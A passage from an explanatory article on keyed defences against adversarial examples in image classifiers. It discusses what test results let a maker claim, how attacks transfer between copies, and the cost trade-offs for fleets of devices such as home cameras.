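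Each new key for Rusu and colleagues' classifier requires training a new network. Their scrambler also uses about as much computation as the large network behind it, which roughly doubles the computation needed to train and use the classifier.

### What a passing result allows a maker to claim

Each test supports a claim about one kind of attacker.

| Result | What the maker can claim | What remains unknown |
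|---|---|---|
| Few attacks transfer, even between the worst pair, and none fools many copies | The tested attacks rarely work for someone with one other copy and one attempt | What happens with more copies or attempts |
| Success stays low as attackers add copies | The same holds for groups with up to the tested number of copies | What larger groups could do |
| Attacks take far more queries than on a model without a key | The key slows the tested query attacks by the measured amount | Whether a better attack needs fewer queries |
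| Accuracy stays high when the attacker has the key | The model resists the tested attacks without any secret | Whether the key adds anything |

Suppose a keyed camera passes the first two tests with ten colluding copies, but an attacker with the key fools it on 95% of images. The maker could state that testers who knew the design and had up to ten other cameras rarely fooled a new one on the first attempt, and give the measured rate with its upper limit. The statement should also say that anyone who gets a camera's key can fool that camera almost every time, and how long it takes to replace the key. It should include the version tested, the perturbation budget and the date of the test.

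The maker couldn't call the camera robust or measure its strength by the number of possible keys. It would also be misleading to rank the camera above hardened models that testers attacked with full knowledge. Rando and colleagues distinguish between preventing typical attacks and withstanding the worst one, and a low transfer rate is evidence of the former.

The claim also needs to be tested again when someone finds a better attack. Block shuffling withstood all the adaptive attacks that AprilPyone and Kiya tried, but a trained bypass broke it two years later.

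### When slowing an attacker is worth the cost

A defence that only slows attackers can still be useful if the delay is long enough. Nasr and colleagues argue that if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours, the defence lacks the kind of security that cryptography gets from computationally hard problems. For one vault camera, a day's delay is almost worthless. If the attacker has to repeat that day's work for each of 10,000 home cameras, the same cluster needs 27 years to break them all. But if the attacker can find one image in a day that fools every camera, the keys delay the attack by only a day.

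The attacker's profit follows a similar pattern. Suppose an attack costs $20,000 to develop, earns $10 per fooled device, and gets one attempt at each. Against 10,000 identical devices, the attacker earns $100,000, for a profit of $80,000. In the fleet where every attack fools 1 copy in 200, he earns about $500 and has no reason to start. In the fleet where 1 attack in 200 fools every copy, he needs about 200 tries to find one that works. If each try costs $10 in computing, he spends another $2,000 and still makes $78,000.

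Even in the better fleet, the protection depends on limiting the attacker's attempts. If he can show each device 139 different images, he will fool about half of the devices. A burglar who expects a million dollars from one vault can also afford the $20,000, even if the attack works on no other camera. Shumailov and colleagues therefore present Sitatapatra as protection against cheap, large-scale attacks. They compare its groups of keys with those that some makers of pay-television smartcards use to stop one successful attack from spreading.

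The maker has to weigh this benefit against the cost of the keys. At 60 processor-hours each, 10,000 keys take 600,000 processor-hours. At $2 an hour, that is $1.2 million, or $120 per device, which is hard to justify for a home camera if a successful attack does only $10 of damage. A component like the attractors costs almost nothing to copy, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by 1.8 percentage points. If each of the 10,000 devices classified 1,000 such images a day, the fleet would make 180,000 more mistakes a day, even if nobody attacked it. Carlini and colleagues note that when attacks are very unlikely and the mistakes they cause do little damage, any loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much.
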